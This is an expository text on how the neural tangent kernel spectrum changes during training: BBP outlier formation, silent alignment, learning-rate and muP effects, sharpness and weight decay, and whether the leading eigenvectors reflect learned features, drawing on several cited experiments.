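An eigenvalue leaves the bulk only when the rank-one term is large enough compared with the random part of WᵀW. Take M = M₀, with weights of variance σ² divided by the width of the layer below. The random part then has eigenvalues from 0 to 4σ², and ‖v‖² and ‖w‖² both start at σ² and grow as σ² cosh(2st). Standard formulas for a random matrix with one enlarged column give the following spectrum, in units of σ²:

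| Time × s | Bulk of Θ/N | Outlier | Squared overlap of its eigenvector with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | none | – |
| 0.66 | 2.0 to 6.0 | at the edge, 6.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.8 to 7.8 | 8.9 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 27.3 to 31.3 | 55.7 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 201.7 to 205.7 | 404 | 0.995 |

The threshold at 0.66 is a BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Below it, the growing term does not separate the largest eigenvalue from the bulk, and above it the eigenvector turns quickly towards the labels.

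With s = 1 and σ = 0.01, the eigenvector already matches the labels almost perfectly at time 3, when the network has learned only 2% of the target. The network reaches half the target at about time 5. By then W is close to vzᵀ, and the kernel changes only in scale. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment, because the kernel aligns with the target before the loss falls noticeably.

At the end of training, Θ/N has the eigenvalue 2s in the direction of the labels and s in the other M₀ − 1 directions. The ratio of 2 does not depend on the number of examples, and in a linear network with L layers it becomes L. With 1,000 examples, the mean outlier in the ReLU example was 190 times as large as the other eigenvalues. A task outlier can therefore be much less prominent than the mean outlier, even though it is more informative about what the network has learned.

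### When alignment comes before learning

In the linear network, alignment takes a time of about 1/s however small the initial weights are, while the delay before the loss falls grows like log(s/σ²). Smaller initial weights therefore separate the two phases. If the separation is complete, the network learns features but still ends up computing nearly the same function as a model that used the final kernel throughout training.

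The separation is less clear in networks with three or more layers, where the alignment time and the learning time both grow like σ^−(L−2), so smaller weights delay both by the same factor. In simulations of three-layer linear networks with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units, alignment still came first.

When the inputs are not whitened, the hidden weights first align with Σz, where Σ is the input covariance matrix, because directions with more variance produce larger gradients. The weights must later turn towards z to fit the target. For two inputs with variances 4 and 1 that contribute equally to the target, the initial direction is off by about 31 degrees. With such inputs the alignment is no longer silent, because the eigenvectors rotate while the loss is falling.

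Atanasov and colleagues also tested a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. The alignment settled at about time 50, while the loss and the kernel's scale began to change only at about time 300. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions on test images well, but regression with the initial kernel did not. A wide residual network trained with Adam on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images behaved similarly. When they whitened CIFAR-10 only partly, the final kernel described the trained ReLU network less accurately, but still much better than the initial kernel.

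### Measuring alignment in trained networks

These experiments measure kernel-target alignment with the formula

yᵀΘy / (‖Θ‖ ‖y‖²)

where ‖Θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if Θ is a positive multiple of yyᵀ. A mean outlier can hide alignment, because it enlarges ‖Θ‖ without contributing to yᵀΘy when the labels average to zero. In the idealised ReLU kernel with 1,000 examples and equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels, the initial alignment is only 0.005. Removing the constant component first raises it to 0.03.

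*Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* removes this component by subtracting the average gradient. Its main experiment trains VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. Each kernel is computed on a batch of 100 images and ten outputs, so it has 1,000 eigenvalues. By the time the network classified all its training images correctly, the largest and the average eigenvalue had both grown more than a hundredfold. The 40 largest eigenvalues made up over 70% of the total, and the effective rank, here the exponential of the spectrum's entropy, had fallen below 10% of its initial value. The mean outlier cannot explain this concentration, because the average gradient had already been subtracted.

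Alignment with the labels rose during the same period and exceeded 0.5 for the kernels of several intermediate layers. Fully connected networks on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same trend. The effect was stronger in deeper networks and at higher learning rates. With a learning rate of 0.003 instead of 0.01, VGG19's minimum effective rank was about three times as high.

When many of the training labels were random, the kernel aligned better with the correct labels of test images than with the partly random labels of the training images. In another experiment, the training set contained 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits and 1,000 randomly labelled ones, and alignment rose faster and further on the ordinary digits. Gradient descent with a fixed kernel also tends to fit correct labels first, but here the kernel itself adapts to them.

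### The learning rate decides whether an outlier forms

Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, isolated the effect of the training method. They trained a network with 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions, with targets that depended mainly on one direction of the input. The activation function was a tanh-like function with mean zero and there were no biases, so the network was centred. All runs started from the same weights:

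| Training | Learning rate | Test error | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | Bulk unchanged |
| Mini-batches | 0.1 | 0.369 | Bulk unchanged |
| Mini-batches | 22 | 0.238 | Bulk and one outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Heavy tail |
| Linearised network | – | 0.319 | Fixed |

A heavy tail means that many eigenvalues spread far above the bulk. When Wang and colleagues varied the learning rate for mini-batch training, the outlier appeared only above a threshold rate, and its eigenvector aligned strongly with the labels. Every run in this comparison continued until the training loss was below 10⁻⁵, so stopping too early does not explain why the outlier was missing at low rates.

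Wang and colleagues also proved that the bulk stays the same under full-batch gradient descent if the network is wide enough relative to the data and only the hidden weights are trained. In their proof, the total change in Θ stays below a constant as the network and dataset grow. Such a change cannot shift the distribution of thousands of eigenvalues, but it can still move a few of them, so an unchanged bulk doesn't rule out feature learning.

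Heavy tails are not a reliable sign of useful features either. When Wang and colleagues drew the initial weights from a heavy-tailed distribution, the trained network kept a heavy tail, but its predictions were worse than a constant prediction. When the targets depended on five directions, the network trained with Adam did better than the others because the large eigenvalues of its weight matrix corresponded to those directions.

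New outliers are harder to recognise on real images. A small convolutional network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes gained none, because its kernel already had several outliers at initialisation. Its test accuracy still ranged from 79% with gradient descent to 86.4% with Adam. The kernel's tail grew heavier in the more accurate networks, which counting outliers would not have shown.

### Feature learning at infinite width

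In the NTK parameterisation, the kernel stays fixed during training in the infinite-width limit, so task outliers cannot form within a fixed training time. The maximal-update parameterisation (μP) avoids this by making the output smaller and the learning rate larger. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) uses a version that divides the output by M instead of √M and multiplies the learning rate by M.

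The smaller output factor divides every gradient by √M and the kernel by M. The larger learning rate restores the initial speed at which the outputs change. But each unit of parameter movement now has a smaller effect, so the parameters must move √M times as far to fit the same targets. The orders of magnitude for a hidden layer are:

| Quantity | NTK parameterisation | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the output | 1/√M | 1/M |
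| Learning rate | 1 | M |
| Change in each hidden activation | 1/√M | 1 |
| Size of the update to a hidden weight matrix | 1 | √M |
| Largest singular value of its initial weights | √M | √M |

The last two rows show why the outliers differ. In a random matrix whose singular values reach about 2√M, an update of size √M can produce an outlier, but an update of size 1 is too small. The threshold is exactly √M for a square matrix and a rank-one update independent of the initial weights.

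At initialisation, the two kernels differ only by the factor M, so a non-centred network's mean outlier has the same size relative to the other eigenvalues in both parameterisations. μP changes which outliers training can add but does not remove this initial outlier.

### Weight outliers and the kernel

Lauditi and colleagues mostly track the singular values of the weight matrices. In the two-layer linear network, this is almost the same as tracking the kernel, because an outlier of WᵀW is also an outlier of WᵀW + ‖v‖² I. The connection is less direct in non-linear networks, because each layer's contribution to the kernel combines forward and backward overlaps, and a large singular value in one weight matrix can affect both.

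The classical BBP formulas assume that the added term is independent of the random matrix, but training updates depend on the initial weights because each gradient is computed from the current weights. Lauditi and colleagues' main technical advance was to derive equations that account for this dependence and predict when each outlier separates from the bulk. The predictions agreed with the measured outliers in a tanh network with three hidden layers, trained on a polynomial that depends on only one direction of a ten-dimensional input.

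The same description fitted μP residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Over thousands of training steps, a few singular values separated from a nearly unchanged bulk. These outliers followed similar paths at widths from 256 to 2,048, so the narrower networks were already close to the wide limit.

The description of a fixed bulk with a few outliers did not fit larger tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the bulk shifted and grew a tail. The bulk also changed in six-layer language models with widths from 192 to 1,536, trained on 4 billion tokens of text. Lauditi and colleagues attribute this to the number of outputs. A language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has far more outputs than hidden units per layer, and each output can add its own direction to the weight updates, so there may be too many directions for a few outliers to represent. A linear model whose number of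 outputs is proportional to its number of hidden units reproduces the change in the bulk, but their analysis covers only its first gradient step.

### Learning rates that transfer across widths

Researchers use μP partly because the best learning rate for a small network often works for a wider one, so they can search for a good rate on a small model instead of a large one. This is called learning-rate transfer. If the largest curvature limits the learning rate, transfer requires this curvature to follow a similar path at every width throughout training.

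*Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) reports measurements of this path. In two-layer convolutional networks trained with cross-entropy, the sharpness was nearly the same at every width under μP, but fell as the width increased under the NTK parameterisation. In some other parameterisations, which also allow feature learning but not learning rate transfer, the sharpness curves for different widths drifted apart during training. Learning rates could transfer even when training did not reach the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers around the critical value. Consistent sharpness therefore seems to matter more for transfer than reaching that edge.

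Lauditi and colleagues connect these measurements to the kernel's top eigenvalue. They studied linear networks in which the width, the input dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion. Under μP, once the outlier had escaped, the top NTK eigenvalue grew at almost the same rate at every width. This eigenvalue also predicted the largest stable learning rate, which varied only weakly with width. Under the NTK parameterisation, the top eigenvalue depended strongly on width and grew less during training in wider networks, as lazy training implies.

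These results make the task outlier a plausible explanation for learning-rate transfer in linear networks, but do not establish it for language models, where the few-outlier description of the weights fails.

### Lower sharpness and better alignment

A falling top eigenvalue can also go along with better alignment. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) connects periods of falling sharpness at the edge of stability with rising kernel-target alignment. The two-layer linear network suggests why. After the hidden weights have aligned, Θ/N has the eigenvalue ‖v‖² + ‖w‖² for the labels and ‖v‖² for everything else. The network fits the target when ‖v‖‖w‖ = s, which many pairs of lengths satisfy:

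| ‖v‖² | ‖w‖² | Top eigenvalue | Others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4s | s/4 | 4.25s | 4s | 1.06 |
| s | s | 2s | s | 2 |

Gradient flow preserves the difference ‖v‖² − ‖w‖². A finite gradient step multiplies it by 1 − η²e², where e is the remaining error along the target. Oscillations at a high learning rate therefore shrink this difference and push the network towards the second row, which has lower sharpness and a more distinct task outlier. However, if the hidden weights start out larger than the output weights, the same balancing reduces the ratio, so lower sharpness does not guarantee better alignment.

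In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) apply a related argument to weight decay. They trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.02, where the critical sharpness is 100. With a weight decay of 0.02, the sharpness settled at about 80, whereas adding the curvature of the penalty to that of the loss predicts a sharpness of 99.98. The loss still rose on some steps and fell over longer periods, as it does at the edge of stability. In convolutional networks, weight decay damped the oscillations but did not lower the sharpness in this way.

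They also found that the largest NTK eigenvalue of the fully connected network, measured after the sharpness had settled, fell as weight decay increased. They inferred that alignment should improve, but did not measure it. The inference uses a lemma adapted from the 2025 work, which assumes that the kernel is a multiple of the input kernel XXᵀ plus a rank-one term along the network's outputs. A ReLU network also has a mean outlier, which may have been the eigenvalue that fell. Repeating the measurement with the average gradient subtracted would help distinguish the two explanations.

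### Do the top eigenvectors show which features a network uses?

*Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* plots the leading eigenvectors as functions of the input for a six-layer network that classifies points in a square by whether they lie inside a disc. After enough training, some of the leading eigenvectors showed circular patterns that followed the boundary of the disc. Over 2,000 steps, the twentieth eigenvalue fell from 1.5% to 0.2% of the first.

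But an eigenvector can match the labels, and so show what the network predicts, without showing how the network makes the prediction. In Waterbirds, for example, the type of bird usually matches the background, so an eigenvector that separates the classes could reflect either one. To find out which, we have to trace the eigenvector back to the input, as Lim and colleagues did with their pixel maps, or evaluate it on images where the bird and background don't match.

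Fan and Wang tested how much label information the leading eigenvectors of the conjugate kernel contain. This kernel consists of the inner products of the last hidden activations, and is the part of the NTK that comes from the output weights. They removed the five strongest components from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, so that the initial eigenvectors would not already predict the classes, and trained a network with four hidden layers to distinguish the two. A new linear classifier fitted to only the two leading components of the last hidden layer had an accuracy on the training images of 51.4% before the network was trained and 96.8% after.

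In a separate experiment with three hidden layers of width 800, large outliers also emerged in the full NTK, and their eigenvectors predicted the labels well. The first two eigenvectors of the conjugate kernel accounted for 96% of the variance of the labels, but this percentage may not apply to the full NTK.

In *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025) tested the NTK's eigenvectors against a known function. They trained networks with two hidden layers, of 25 and 20 tanh units, to infer parton distribution functions, which describe how the quarks and gluons in a proton share its momentum. For this test, they generated synthetic measurements from the known function and tracked the kernel at 50 values of the momentum fraction in 100 separately initialised networks.

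The kernel changed considerably during roughly the first 20,000 training steps and then nearly stopped. In the first phase, the third to fifth eigenvalues grew by a factor of 10 to 100, and in the network examined most closely, the loss dropped sharply at the same time. Adding noise to the synthetic data made little difference to the eigenvalues. The leading eigenvectors also moved away from patterns that the measurements could not detect.

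Chiefa and colleagues then measured how much of the known function lay outside the span of the leading eigenvectors. With six or seven eigenvectors, this error dropped as the kernel settled and then stayed low. With four or five, it increased later in training. Part of what the network had learned therefore lay outside the span of the eigenvectors with the very largest eigenvalues, and recovering it required the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues had grown during training. They write in one figure caption that four eigenvectors are enough, which contradicts the increase in error they measured with four.

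Individual eigenvectors also become ambiguous when their eigenvalues are nearly equal. If two eigenvalues are the same, any rotation of their eigenvectors within the plane they span is equally valid, and a small change in the weights or the data can select a different pair. When a classifier has several similar outliers, the space spanned by their eigenvectors is therefore more meaningful than any one eigenvector.
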